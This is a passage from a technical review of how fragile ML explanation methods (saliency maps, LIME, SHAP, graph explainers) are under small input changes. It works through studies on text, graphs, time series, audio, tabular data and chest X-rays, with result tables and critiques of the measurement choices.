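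Their new attack, TransformerExplanationAttack, hides a word and asks a language model trained to fill gaps for 15 replacements that fit the context. The table compares it with TextExplanationFooler on two texts:

| Original | Attack | Part of the altered text | Correlation of maps | Similarity of texts | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "press the delete key" | New | "hit the delete key" | −0.05 | 0.98 | 30 |
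| "press the delete key" | Earlier | "newspaper the delete key" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| Item on "new wi-fi chips" | New | "wireless wi-fi chips" | 0.27 | 0.98 | 20 |
| Item on "new wi-fi chips" | Earlier | "nouveau wi-fi chips" | 0.28 | 0.91 | 4 |

For most combinations of model and explanation method, the new attack gave a k that was 30% to 50% higher when text distance was measured by sentence embeddings, and 50% to 150% higher when it was measured by perplexity. It also changed the maps more while producing more fluent texts, so clumsy wording can't be the main reason that the maps change.

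The value of k should be read with care, though, because its divisor is so small. If the similarity of the texts rises from 0.97 to 0.98, k increases by half even if the maps are the same. A fluent substitution can also change the meaning, since the gap-filling model is given the context but not the hidden word. In one football item, the attack changes "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers", which sets Pittsburgh's quarterback against his own team, yet the sentence encoder still gives the texts a similarity of 0.97. Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, tried BERT as a source of synonyms and rejected it because its suggestions were often unrelated to the original word.

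Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, used the same ratio with a sentence encoder for medical text. They found fragile maps in drug reviews, abstracts of cancer research and hospital discharge summaries. The objection about meaning largely doesn't apply to one of their examples, in which a patient writes of not feeling "much better or happier" on an antidepressant and the attack changes "happier" to "anything". The meaning barely changes and the model's confidence stays at 1.0, but the cosine similarity between the maps, which runs from −1 to 1, is −0.32. The automatic check on meaning still has limits, since the medical encoder gave a similarity of 0.93 to a text in which "sexual dysfunction" had become "nerve dysfunction", a different side effect.

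An attack seems to need to damage the text visibly to change a LIME explanation much. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attack on a patient's description of headaches. When the explanation is still 60% similar to the original, the attack has only changed "pain relievers" to "agony relievers". When the similarity has fallen to 30%, the patient has "been assuming headaches" and "ai strived taking" the medicine.

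### Typos, synonyms and masked words

Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, studied noise rather than a search for the most damaging change. They used seven kinds:

- inserting a random letter
- replacing a letter at random
- replacing a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard
- writing words with digits in place of letters
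- substituting synonyms
- replacing words with the token that marks a hidden word
- replacing words with the token that marks an unknown word

They applied each kind to between 5% and 95% of the words, on five transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-2 and OPT) and three datasets in which people had marked the important words.

They concluded that realistic noise, such as synonyms and typing errors, had minimal effect on accuracy and explanations, while masking had a drastic effect. They also compared saliency maps before and after altering 5% of the words. Integrated gradients was the steadiest method overall on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, but SmoothGrad was steadier on GPT-2 and OPT. Guided backpropagation, usually among the weaker methods, did best on OPT.

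This does not prove that synonyms are harmless, for three reasons. Marjanović and colleagues could find synonyms for only about 16% of the words in the film reviews and 18% in the tweets, so at high noise levels the synonym texts had changed far less than the masked ones. Their main measure of explanation quality was agreement with the words that people had marked, and a saliency map can change a lot without agreeing less with those words. They also added noise whether or not it changed the model's prediction, so some of the effect of masking may come from changed predictions.

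Masking is an odd kind of small change. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, found that hiding words moves a text's internal representation away from those of the training texts, and that the model's behaviour on such texts is hard to predict. They hid the most important words in Wikipedia comments one by one and compared two toxic-comment classifiers with almost equal accuracy. RoBERTa kept the same label throughout for 86% of the comments, but BERT did so for only 9%. LIME and other methods that compute their scores by hiding words depend on how the model behaves on such texts.

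A typo can change a saliency map much more if someone chooses where to put it. Atmakuri and colleagues attacked integrated gradients on a RoBERTa model that classifies sentences from film reviews. An attack succeeded if the model's label stayed the same and the similarity between the saliency maps before and after the change fell below a threshold. Misspellings succeeded for 86% of the sentences and synonyms for 67%, with fewer than two words changed on average. Changing a word's grammatical form succeeded for 40% and deleting words for 32%.

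This ranking is partly due to which words each attack targeted. The misspelling attack changed the highest-scoring word, whose importance then had to shift to other words, while the deletion attack removed the lowest-scoring words. So the results don't contradict those of Marjanović and colleagues, who averaged over several ways of choosing words, including at random.

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, searched for the synonyms that most changed the saliency map, under the stricter condition that the model's score for the predicted class could change by no more than a fixed amount. The table gives the average rank correlation between the maps before and after the attack, for 200 texts per dataset. Occlusion here replaces one token at a time with a neutral value.

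| Method | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, Yelp | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Gradient × input | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Random scores | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.32 | −0.24 |

The plain gradient stays fairly stable even in a worst-case search, which is the best evidence here that fragility in text depends on the method. Two random maps should have a correlation of about 0, but the average in the last row is well below that because the search keeps the most different of many candidates. LIME's scores are also partly random, so some of its poor result probably comes from this selection.

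Yin and colleagues also proposed a method that moves the embeddings in several small steps that lower the model's score, then ranks each token by how far its embedding moved. On BERT, it matched the plain gradient on SST-2 and did slightly better on Yelp, reaching 0.83.

### Whether the classifier or the explainer changes

Both the model and the method affect the correlations in Yin and colleagues' table. On the same BERT classifier for SST-2, the correlation ranges from 0.34 to 0.85 depending on the method. For gradient × input, it doubles from 0.34 to 0.69 when a BiLSTM replaces BERT. Yin and colleagues acknowledged that their test could not be used to determine whether the model or the method causes a low score.

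Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to determine whether fragile explanations come mainly from the model or from the explanation method. They added random noise either to the word embeddings, which affects both, or to the model's output probabilities, which affects only the explanation method. They tested LIME and two ways of estimating SHAP-style scores on three kinds of network and four datasets. Noise in the embeddings changed the ranking of the words, while noise in the probabilities left it unchanged at every noise level, so they concluded that the model was the likely main source of fragility.

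The arithmetic of their test may have guaranteed this result. Their formula adds one noise term ε to each class and rescales:

new probability = (P + ε) / (sum of P + ε over all classes)

Suppose every altered copy of the text gets the same noise, 0.3 for the predicted class and 0.1 for the other. The divisor is then always 1.4. If hiding one word lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and hiding another lowers it to 0.8, the drops of 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.21 and 0.07. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking can't change. Adding new noise to each copy would test whether the ranking is stable. But the strongest noise had a standard deviation of 1, which would swamp probabilities between 0 and 1, so the rankings could hardly have stayed so steady if each copy had received new noise.

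Tang and colleagues' second argument is better. LIME fits its word scores by solving a set of linear equations, and the condition number of those equations indicates how much they can magnify small errors. In simulations, the condition number was always below 7 for 20-word texts and mostly below 13 for texts of up to 40 words. They cite 30 as the limit for a stable system. This suggests that LIME doesn't greatly amplify small errors in the probabilities, but the argument leaves out LIME's random choice of altered copies. That choice makes LIME itself unstable, so Burger and colleagues measured this instability before they attacked it.

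If the model is the main problem, a more robust model should have more stable maps. Sinha and colleagues trained a BERT on adversarial examples made by TextFooler, then attacked its integrated-gradients maps by replacing under 10% of the words. The rank correlation between the original and attacked maps fell to 0.53 on SST-2 and 0.38 on AG News, compared with 0.73 and 0.63 for random replacements. For DistilBERT, which had no adversarial training, the correlations under attack were 0.65 and 0.81. The adversarially trained BERT therefore had less stable maps than DistilBERT, even though it held its confidence better as more words changed. However, the published comparison doesn't include an ordinary BERT, so it can't show whether adversarial training made the maps more stable, less stable or neither.

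Training against changes in the attributions looks more promising than adversarial training. In the antidepressant review, adversarial training raised the similarity between the maps only from −0.32 to −0.05, while training against attribution changes raised it to 0.79. This is a single review, and the attack replaced different words in different models, but Ivankay and colleagues report that both kinds of training made maps more robust.

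An unstable map may also be a useful warning about the model. Marjanović and colleagues found that the kinds of noise that disturbed the maps most typically also hurt accuracy most. Writing words with digits made BERT much less accurate with little or no rise in its measured uncertainty. In such cases, an unstable map could reveal a problem that isn't visible in the model's confidence score.

### When "vomit" and "puked" count as different words

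*The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) gives the example of a patient with heartburn, where the LIME explanation ranks "vomit" third, with a score of 0.35. After the attack, "puked" ranks third, with a score of 0.34. A reader would consider this part of the explanation unchanged, but a measure that compares spellings counts one word as lost and another as new.

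Burger and colleagues tested how much this matters in 2025. They attacked LIME on DistilBERT using different similarity measures, 50 texts at a time, and counted an attack as successful once the similarity fell below a threshold. They then rescored the successful attacks, giving partial credit for a replacement close in meaning to the original. These are the success rates for a threshold of 60%:

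| Measure | Gender bias, exact words | Gender bias, synonyms credited | Symptoms, exact words | Symptoms, synonyms credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 100% | 5% | 100% | 18% |
| Spearman's footrule | 100% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Kendall's tau, as defined there | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 28% | 0% | 28% | 10% |

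The Jaccard index is the number of words that two lists share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists. The gender-bias texts average 11 words. If an explanation lists all 11 and the attack replaces three of them, the lists share 8 of 14 distinct words, or 57%. The attack has succeeded even if no score has changed.

Kendall's tau normally counts the pairs of words whose order has reversed. The formula in the 2025 paper instead counts the positions at which the two lists differ. If A, B, C, D, E becomes B, A, D, C, E, eight of the ten pairs keep their order, but only one of the five positions matches. This difference explains much of the near-total success rate, so that rate is weak evidence about results under the usual version of the measure.

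Crediting synonyms can also go too far. Burger and colleagues measured closeness in meaning with ordinary word embeddings instead of counter-fitted ones, so even an antonym can get credit. They also only rescored old attacks, and new attacks aimed at the corrected measures might succeed more often. Rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5 hardly changes when synonyms get credit, which suggests that some of the reordering near the top of the lists is real. But p = 0.5 gives first place so much weight that swapping the top two words is enough for an attack to count as a success.

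The objection applies mainly to LIME, whose explanations are lists of words. Ivankay and colleagues compared gradient maps position by position, so replacing a word with a synonym counts as no change if the score at that position stays the same. The correlation of −0.05 for "hit the delete key" therefore can't come from treating "press" and "hit" as unrelated words.

### What text shares with images

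For both text and images, a saliency map can change a great deal while the model's output barely changes, and the size of the change in the map depends on both the model and the saliency method. The disputes about measurement are also similar, since top-k intersection counts a shift in importance to a neighboring pixel as a mismatch, and the Jaccard index does the same for a shift to a synonym.

Text has no equivalent of a brightness change too small to see, because every replaced word is visible. Readers have to judge whether the new text means the same as the original, since sentence encoders are an unreliable measure of this. An attacker also gains less over random changes with text than with images.

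The ranking of saliency methods by robustness also differs between images and text. Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients more robust than the plain gradient on photographs, but Yin and colleagues found the reverse on most of their text tests. The text attacks only push a saliency map away from the original, whereas targeted attacks on images make it match a map chosen in advance.

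## Graphs, time series, sound and tables, 2020 to 2026

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the accounts and friendships of a social network. An edge, like a word, is either present or absent, so no change to it is too small to see. Time series, sound recordings and most columns of a table contain numbers that can change gradually, as pixels do. The clearest evidence outside images and text comes from graphs, even though the image attacks might seem easier to extend to these other kinds of data.

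### How an explainer picks the important edges

A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers describing each node, such as an atom's type. Each layer combines every node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after two layers a node's numbers depend on all the nodes within two steps. The network then labels either a single node (is this account malicious?) or the whole graph (does this molecule cause mutations?).

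The explanation is usually a short list of edges. GNNExplainer, a widely used method, gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1 that scales how much information passes along it. It then uses gradient descent to lower

loss(M) = prediction error with the edges scaled by M + penalty on M

The first term rises when the mask weakens edges that the prediction depends on. The penalty rises with the number of edges kept and pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. The k edges with the highest values become the explanation. PGExplainer uses a similar loss but trains a second network to produce the masks, so it does not have to be retrained for each graph. GSAT penalises mask values that differ from a chosen rate.

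A loss of this kind can have several good solutions, just as a loan decision can have several minimal explanations. For example, if a network flags any account connected to a known fraudster, and one account is connected to two known fraudsters, a small change elsewhere in the graph may affect which of the two edges the explainer reports.

### Replacing an explanation by changing two edges

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, searched for edge changes that replace as much of the explanation as possible. The altered graph has to meet four requirements:

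- It differs from the original by at most a fixed number of added or deleted edges. The budget was 2 for molecules and online discussions, and 10 for a large network of products that people buy together.
- It still contains every edge of the original explanation. Otherwise the attacker could simply delete those edges.
- The network gives it the correct label, as before.
- The numbers of edges per node follow nearly the same distribution as before, according to a statistical test.

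The attacker knows the explainer's loss and which edges are in its explanation, but not their mask values or how the explainer was trained. Since the loss includes the graph network's prediction error, the attacker also needs a way to evaluate that network.

Trying every combination of edges would take too long, so the researchers designed two faster attacks. The loss-based attack fixes the mask values of the original explanatory edges at 0.7 and learns masks for all other existing and possible edges. The learned masks indicate which additions and deletions would affect the explainer's loss most.

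The deduction-based attack estimates what the explainer will learn. Gradient descent raises the mask values of the original explanatory edges only if doing so lowers the loss. The attack therefore compares the loss when those edges are switched off with the loss when their masks are set to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. If switching them on lowers the loss from 1.2 to 0.2, the explainer will probably select them. If two new edges supply much of the same evidence, the loss without the original edges might be only 0.4. Switching the original edges on then lowers the loss by just 0.2, and other edges may take their place. The attack searches for changes to the graph that make this reduction smaller.

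Both attacks then try each way of splitting the budget between additions and deletions, run the explainer on the graphs that meet the requirements, and keep the one with the most different explanation. The table gives the average share of explanatory edges that dropped out:

| Data and explainer | Random changes | Loss-based | Deduction-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, GNNExplainer | 35% | 63% | 65% |
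| Molecules, PGExplainer | 45% | 65% | 65% |
| Molecules, GSAT | 26% | 69% | 70% |
| Products, GNNExplainer | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| Products, PGExplainer | 8% | 36% | 36% |
| Products, GSAT | 12% | 31% | 32% |

Changing about 2% of the edges in the 40 molecules, which averaged 97 edges each, replaced roughly two thirds of the explanation. For PGExplainer, however, random changes caused more than two thirds of that effect. On the product network, random changes did little, so most of the effect came from the search.

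Some of the damage may be noise from the explainer. Li, Pang and colleagues later avoided GNNExplainer in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) because it can give very different explanations of the same graph on different runs. The 35% for random changes to molecules includes any such variation. As with the text attacks on LIME, choosing the best of several candidates may inflate the results further, and only repeated runs would show by how much.

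The attack also disrupted explainers it had not targeted. On the altered molecules, a gradient-based explainer lost 54% of its original edges, compared with 18% after random changes. Three other kinds of explainer lost 35% to 40%, compared with 11% to 18% after random changes. Noise in GNNExplainer cannot account for these results, because they came from other explainers.

Li, Pang and colleagues also tried the deduction-based attack with a generic loss, without knowing the explainer's own loss. On molecules, it replaced between 43% and 49% of the explanation. For PGExplainer, this was only slightly more than random changes replaced, and less than the 56% replaced by deleting the highest-scored edges outside the explanation. However, the deletion attack requires the mask values, which the generic-loss attack doesn't need.

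These experiments meet all four conditions for a fragile explanation in the looser sense, which requires the same label but not the same confidence. The least certain condition is that the change is small. In a molecule, a new edge is a new chemical bond, which may produce a different substance or one that cannot exist. The statistical test checks how many edges the nodes have, not the chemistry. Changing two edges in a social network is easier to accept as a small change, since people often gain and lose contacts.

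### GXAttack and the accuracy of the explanation

Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, developed a white-box attack at about the same time. Their GXAttack assumes full access to the graph network and to PGExplainer. It gives every pair of nodes a probability of being flipped, meaning that an existing edge disappears or a missing one appears. Unlike edges, probabilities can change gradually, so the attack can adjust them by following the gradient of

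− (cross-entropy between old and new predictions) + β · (1 − cosine similarity of old and new explanations)

The first term keeps the predicted probabilities close to the original ones, and the second moves the explanation away from the original. After 100 steps, the attack samples actual flips from the flip probabilities, with a limit of 10 or 15.

The researchers tested the attack on seven artificial graphs with between 59 and 1,018 nodes. The label depends on a known pattern of edges, such as a small house shape, so they could check each explanation against the true pattern. They scored accuracy as the number of edges the two share, divided by the number of distinct edges in both combined. On the graph where the attack worked best, accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.38 after an average of 5.6 flips. If the explanation and the true pattern each had six edges, this would be equivalent to a drop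 from 4.7 shared edges to 3.3. On the graph where the attack worked worst, accuracy fell from 0.31 to 0.22.

At most 0.2% of the nodes changed label, but the probability of the predicted class changed by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, so these results do not meet the stricter definition. The attack also had less effect on nodes that the network classified with over 90% confidence. Li, Geisler and colleagues suggest this is because explanations for those nodes were already less accurate and the nodes' probabilities had little room to change.

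How much the explanations changed depends on the measure. The cosine similarity between explanations before and after the attack stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. Flipping 15 random edges lowered it to 0.80 on the smallest graph, but reduced accuracy there by only 0.04. Li, Geisler and colleagues concluded that cosine similarity does not reliably show whether an attack succeeded, and relied on accuracy instead.

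Accuracy has a problem of its own, which shows up in their test of whether the attack carries over to other explainers. One of these "explainers" picks edges at random. It has no reasoning to disrupt, but its accuracy fell too:

| Artificial graph | PGExplainer | Random choice of edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 to 0.51 (−30%) | 0.18 to 0.15 (−21%) |
| 2 | 0.65 to 0.35 (−46%) | 0.17 to 0.10 (−44%) |
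| 3 | 0.49 to 0.30 (−37%) | 0.14 to 0.10 (−24%) |
| 4 | 0.47 to 0.31 (−34%) | 0.12 to 0.09 (−27%) |
| 5 | 0.45 to 0.29 (−37%) | 0.13 to 0.10 (−22%) |
| 6 | 0.33 to 0.23 (−32%) | 0.13 to 0.09 (−35%) |

Part of the fall probably comes from the altered graph rather than from a misled explainer. GXAttack's constraints allow it to delete edges of the true pattern. No explainer can find a deleted edge, but the score still counts it as missing. New edges near the node also give an explainer more ways to be wrong. The same caution applies to the drops for GNNExplainer (0.71 to 0.40 on the second graph) and Grad-CAM (0.71 to 0.40).

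The comparison with random flips is not very informative either. The second graph has about 300 nodes and 45,000 possible edges, so most random flips land too far from the node being explained to affect a two-layer network's output for it. Random rewiring close to the node reduced accuracy to 0.05, but it also changed the labels of 20% of the nodes and could destroy the true pattern. A fairer comparison would have restricted random flips to the neighbourhood and protected the true pattern.

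*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* gives stronger evidence than GXAttack because its attacks had to leave the original explanatory edges in place. GXAttack mainly adds gradient-based search, which attackers can't use when they substitute words.

### A guarantee based on votes

The usual way to certify an image explanation adds normally distributed noise, which makes no sense for edges that are either present or absent. For graphs, Li, Pang and colleagues instead proposed XGNNCert in 2025, which they describe as the first graph explainer with a proven guarantee. It splits the graph into parts and lets them vote:

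1. A fixed formula assigns every possible edge, whether or not the graph contains it, to one of T groups. By default T is 70.
2. For each group, the program builds one graph from the group's real edges. It then adds every possible edge from 30% of the other groups as filler.
3. The graph network labels all 70 graphs, and the label with the most votes wins.
4. The explainer runs on each graph that received the winning label and gives one vote to every edge in its top 30%. The k real edges with the most votes become the explanation.

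The filler is necessary because one seventieth of a graph's edges would give an explainer almost no information. Without the filler, explanation accuracy fell to between 4% and 10%. The filler includes all possible edges of the chosen groups, so it doesn't depend on which edges the graph has. An attacker who adds or removes an edge therefore changes only one of the 70 graphs.

The guarantee comes from counting votes. Altering one graph can remove at most one vote from one edge and add at most one to another, so M changed edges can narrow a gap by at most 2M votes. If an edge leads a rival by 13 votes, six changes cannot overturn its lead.

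At least λ of the k explanatory edges are guaranteed to remain if the explanatory edge with the λ-th most votes stays ahead of the edge outside the explanation with the (k − λ + 1)-th most votes, counting edges that the attacker might add. For example, with k = 5 and λ = 2, fewer than two explanatory edges can remain only if at least four other edges enter the top five, which cannot happen if the second-best explanatory edge has more votes than the fourth-best other edge. The same kind of count protects the label. As long as the attacker does not delete explanatory edges, this certificate holds with certainty, unlike the certificates for images based on random noise.

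On artificial graphs containing a house pattern, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two of the five true edges would remain in the explanation after any set of changes up to a certain size, which averaged 6.2 changes. That is more than the two-edge attacks make, but three of the five edges could still disappear. Certificates for ImageNet pictures covered only changes hundreds of times smaller than those used in attacks.

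Li, Pang and colleagues report that the method maintains the accuracy of the original explainers, but in their results accuracy dropped on real molecules. With PGExplainer and 70 groups, explanation accuracy fell from 74% to 73% on the house graphs, but from 55% to 47% on molecules with benzene rings and from 53% to 37% on a second molecular dataset. Using 50 groups reduced the losses, though more groups generally give stronger guarantees.

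The method also runs the explainer up to 70 times. For a graph of 1,000 nodes, the filler adds about 150,000 edges to each of the 70 graphs. The explanation describes the vote among those graphs, not the prediction the network would make on the original graph.

The grouping introduces a new source of instability because the formula uses the numbers assigned to the nodes. Renumbering the nodes of the same graph puts the edges into different groups, which can change the explanation. The researchers found that the method's overall performance was fairly stable across numberings, but this does not guarantee a stable explanation for each graph.

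### Time series: changing the label but not the explanation

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a heart trace, often from several sensors at once. Its saliency map scores each sensor at each moment. An attacker can change every measurement slightly, so a budget for the size of the changes works much as it does for pixels.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, write that nobody had systematically examined manipulated explanations for time series. Their attack, TSEF, changes the predicted label while keeping the explanation focused on a chosen part of the series, which is the reverse of a fragile explanation. Someone who checks an alarm using the explanation would then see the expected evidence for a wrong diagnosis.

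The attack has full access to the classifier and the explainer, and may change each value by up to 10% of the series' range. It alternates between finding the short stretches of the series that most influence both goals and altering those stretches. To alter them, it splits them into waves of different frequencies and strengthens or weakens each wave, which changes a trend or rhythm instead of scattering small edits everywhere.

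Wang and colleagues designed it this way because of a theorem about dense changes, which alter every value at once. Let d be the number of values in the series and Ω the region where the explanation should stay. Suppose an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that favours the wrong label. Under the theorem's assumptions, the expected total attribution outside Ω is at least

c · ε · (d − |Ω|)

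where |Ω| is the number of values in the region and c is a positive constant. The proof looks at how each score outside Ω responds to the change. It assumes that a fixed share of these scores respond at an average rate of at least γ, that they start near zero and that curvature is limited. For a suitable range of ε, each of them then ends up at γ · ε/2 or more on average. In a series of 360 values with a region of 40, if half of the 320 outside values gain 0.01 each, the total outside is 1.6.

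The theorem assumes that many scores outside Ω are sensitive to the change, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The growth with d also can't continue if a program rescales the scores to sum to 1, because the total outside Ω then never exceeds 1, so the sensitivity γ would have to shrink as the series got longer.

Experiments with a transformer classifier, three explainers and six datasets show attribution spreading. The table compares TSEF with a standard attack that targets only the label. Agreement is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if the map ranks all the reference points above all the others.

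| Dataset and explainer | Label changed, standard | Agreement, standard | Label changed, TSEF | Agreement, TSEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial (LowVar), TimeX++ | 85% | 0.26 | 85% | 0.85 |
| Artificial (SeqComb-MV), TimeX++ | 75% | 0.48 | 79% | 0.66 |
| Artificial (SeqComb-MV), integrated gradients | 73% | 0.18 | 78% | 0.33 |
| Heart traces, TimeX++ | 95% | 0.64 | 95% | 0.71 |

TimeX++, an explainer designed for time series, learns a mask over the measurements. On the first dataset, the TSEF attack changed as many labels as the standard attack while leaving the explanation mostly unchanged. On heart traces, the explanation stayed fairly close to the reference even under the standard attack, so TSEF offered little advantage.

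A stable explanation therefore does not prove that a prediction is trustworthy. But the successful attacks do not meet two conditions for a fragile explanation, because they change the label and aim to keep the map the same. A classifier could be vulnerable to TSEF even if its explanations never change while its label stays the same.

The theorem may be more relevant to fragility than the attack is. Its proof uses the direction of the change but does not require the label to flip. The same calculation would apply to a dense change that preserves the label, provided the scores outside Ω were equally sensitive to it. Experiments would be needed to test that condition.

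A dataset of brain recordings of epileptic seizures provides indirect evidence. The standard attack changed the label of only 19% of the series. For this dataset, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with the top 10% of scores in the original map, so an unchanged map would score 1. After the attack, the average was 0.66 for TimeX++ and 0.62 for integrated gradients. If these averages include all the attacked series, the 81% that kept their label averaged at most 0.81 and 0.77, so their maps must have changed somewhat even though the attack did not target the explanation.

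This falls short of a proper test because the attack was designed to change the label, so the classifier's confidence may have dropped sharply. The attack's budget, 10% of the range, was also more than three times the largest that Ghorbani and colleagues used for images. An attack that pushed the map away from the original while holding the classifier's output constant would provide direct evidence.

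### Sound: looking for the cause of a wrong label

Audio classifiers usually convert a recording into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one side, pitch along the other and loudness as brightness. An explanation can then highlight patches of the spectrogram as it would patches of a photograph. A change to the recording counts as small if people can hardly hear it.

Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, tested LIME on a network that detects singing in 1.6-second excerpts of songs. They altered excerpts so that the network's label switched between "singing" and "no singing", then used LIME to explain the wrong label. They reasoned that a good explanation should point to the altered parts, because the alterations had caused the switch.

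LIME divided each spectrogram into 20 rectangles. The researchers took its three highest-scoring rectangles and applied only the part of the alteration inside them to the original excerpt. This changed 32% of the labels from "singing" to "no singing", and 41% in the other direction. Choosing the rectangles where the alteration was strongest changed many more labels.

In a second experiment, they altered only one, three or five rectangles and checked whether LIME picked the same ones. When they altered one rectangle, LIME picked it in fewer than half of 52 cases. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the explanations were somewhat informative but unreliable. On photographs, LIME did at least as well as choosing the strongest alterations, so its poor results here may depend on the kind of data, the classifier or how LIME divides the input.

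The test may also be too harsh on LIME. LIME estimates how much a whole rectangle contributes, including the original sound, while the test concerns only what the alteration added. Suppose the network predicts "no singing" when a sum is positive. Rectangle A contributes 2, rectangle B contributes −1 and the rest contribute −2, so the sum is −1 and the label is "singing". An attacker raises B's contribution to 1, and the label switches. LIME would correctly rank A above B, because A still contributes more, but under the test this would be a failure to find the cause of the switch.

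Hoedt and colleagues provide evidence about whether explanations identify what caused a wrong prediction. Their work does not test fragility, because the label changes and they do not measure how much the explanation differs between two excerpts with the same label. The curvature account gives a reason to expect fragile explanations for recordings, which contain many values, but only an attack on the explanation could confirm this.

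### Tables: LIME, SHAP and a disguised model

A table has one row per case, such as a loan applicant, and one column per fact, such as income or age. An explanation gives each column a score. A single limit ε makes little sense when one column is in euros and another in years, so a tester has to scale each column, for example by how much it normally varies. Some columns, such as region or type of job, can't change slightly. Others have to change together, like income and taxes.

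The best-known attack on explanations of tables alters the model rather than the row being explained. LIME and SHAP query a model on many artificial rows, which often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to recognise the artificial rows and used it to switch between two models. It sent real people's rows to a biased model, for instance one that used only race, and artificial rows to a harmless model that used an irrelevant column. LIME and SHAP mostly queried the harmless model, so their explanations could hide the bias.

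This attack requires control over the model, as in the disguised loan model of Anders and colleagues. It therefore does not show that two nearly identical applicants would get different explanations from an ordinary model.

There is little evidence on that question. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did test changes to the input and found LIME and SHAP unstable on a small neural network, but their data had two synthetic columns and was very different from a bank's records.

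SHAP scores should be stable when the model's output changes only gradually, because they are weighted sums of its outputs on rows that mix the applicant's values with reference values. One example is a model that outputs the larger of two inputs, with (0, 0) as the reference. SHAP gives scores of 0.51 and 0.50 at (1.01, 1.00), and 0.50 and 0.51 at (1.00, 1.01). Each score changes by only 0.01 between these points, while the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

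Many models for tables don't change gradually, however. Decision trees, which are common in this field, split cases at fixed thresholds. Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 0.8 if income exceeds €50,000 or savings exceed €10,000, and 0.2 otherwise. The reference applicant has neither. The table gives the SHAP scores for two applicants who each have €12,000 in savings:

| Income | Model's output | Score for income | Score for savings |
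|---|---|---|---|
| €50,100 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| €49,900 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

A €200 difference in income removes income from the explanation, although the model and its output stay the same. This meets even the strict definition of a fragile explanation, and the example has only two columns and no sampling noise. Both explanations are correct, since an income of €49,900 does not help the applicant under this rule. LIME can behave similarly. By default, its standard software sorts each numeric column into a few ranges, so a tiny change can move a value near the edge of one range into the next.

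So explanations for tabular data can be fragile even without the thousands of input features that make image saliency maps easy to attack. How often this happens depends on how many real cases lie close to a relevant threshold, and we cannot learn that number from an invented example.

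## Medical scans, black-box attacks and image–text models, 2021 to 2026

The first attacks on explanations used everyday photographs and convolutional classifiers, and the attacker usually had full access to the classifier. Later experiments have covered medical scans, attackers who see only outputs and explanations, and models that match images with text. All of them still alter pixels, so they extend the finding that explanations are fragile to new models and new kinds of explanation more than to new kinds of data.

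### Steering the maps of chest X-rays

Ghorbani and colleagues imagined a doctor using a saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy. In *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Explainability in Medical AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2021) attacked saliency maps for real chest X-rays. They extended the work in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2024), which covers 191,229 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, and 7,022 brain MRI scans.

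The X-ray tests used two networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, and five findings, such as fluid around the lungs. The attack pushed the saliency map towards a chosen target while keeping the network's score for the finding close to its original value. The table gives the structural similarity of the altered maps to the original and target maps, for ResNet-152 and atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung). The XRAI method scores whole regions instead of single pixels.

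| Method | Similarity to original map | Similarity to target map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| XRAI | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 0.72 |

The altered gradient map is almost the same as the target. The original map scores around 0.45 against the altered map, so it probably scored about the same against the target, and the attack therefore moved the map most of the way there. Grad-CAM's coarse maps were the hardest to steer toward the target, but they also ended up furthest from the originals.

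The networks' accuracy hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues measured it by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a network scores a random scan with the finding higher than a random scan without it. For atelectasis, the area stayed at 0.83 or 0.84. It is calculated over the whole set of scans, so the scores of individual scans could still have changed noticeably.

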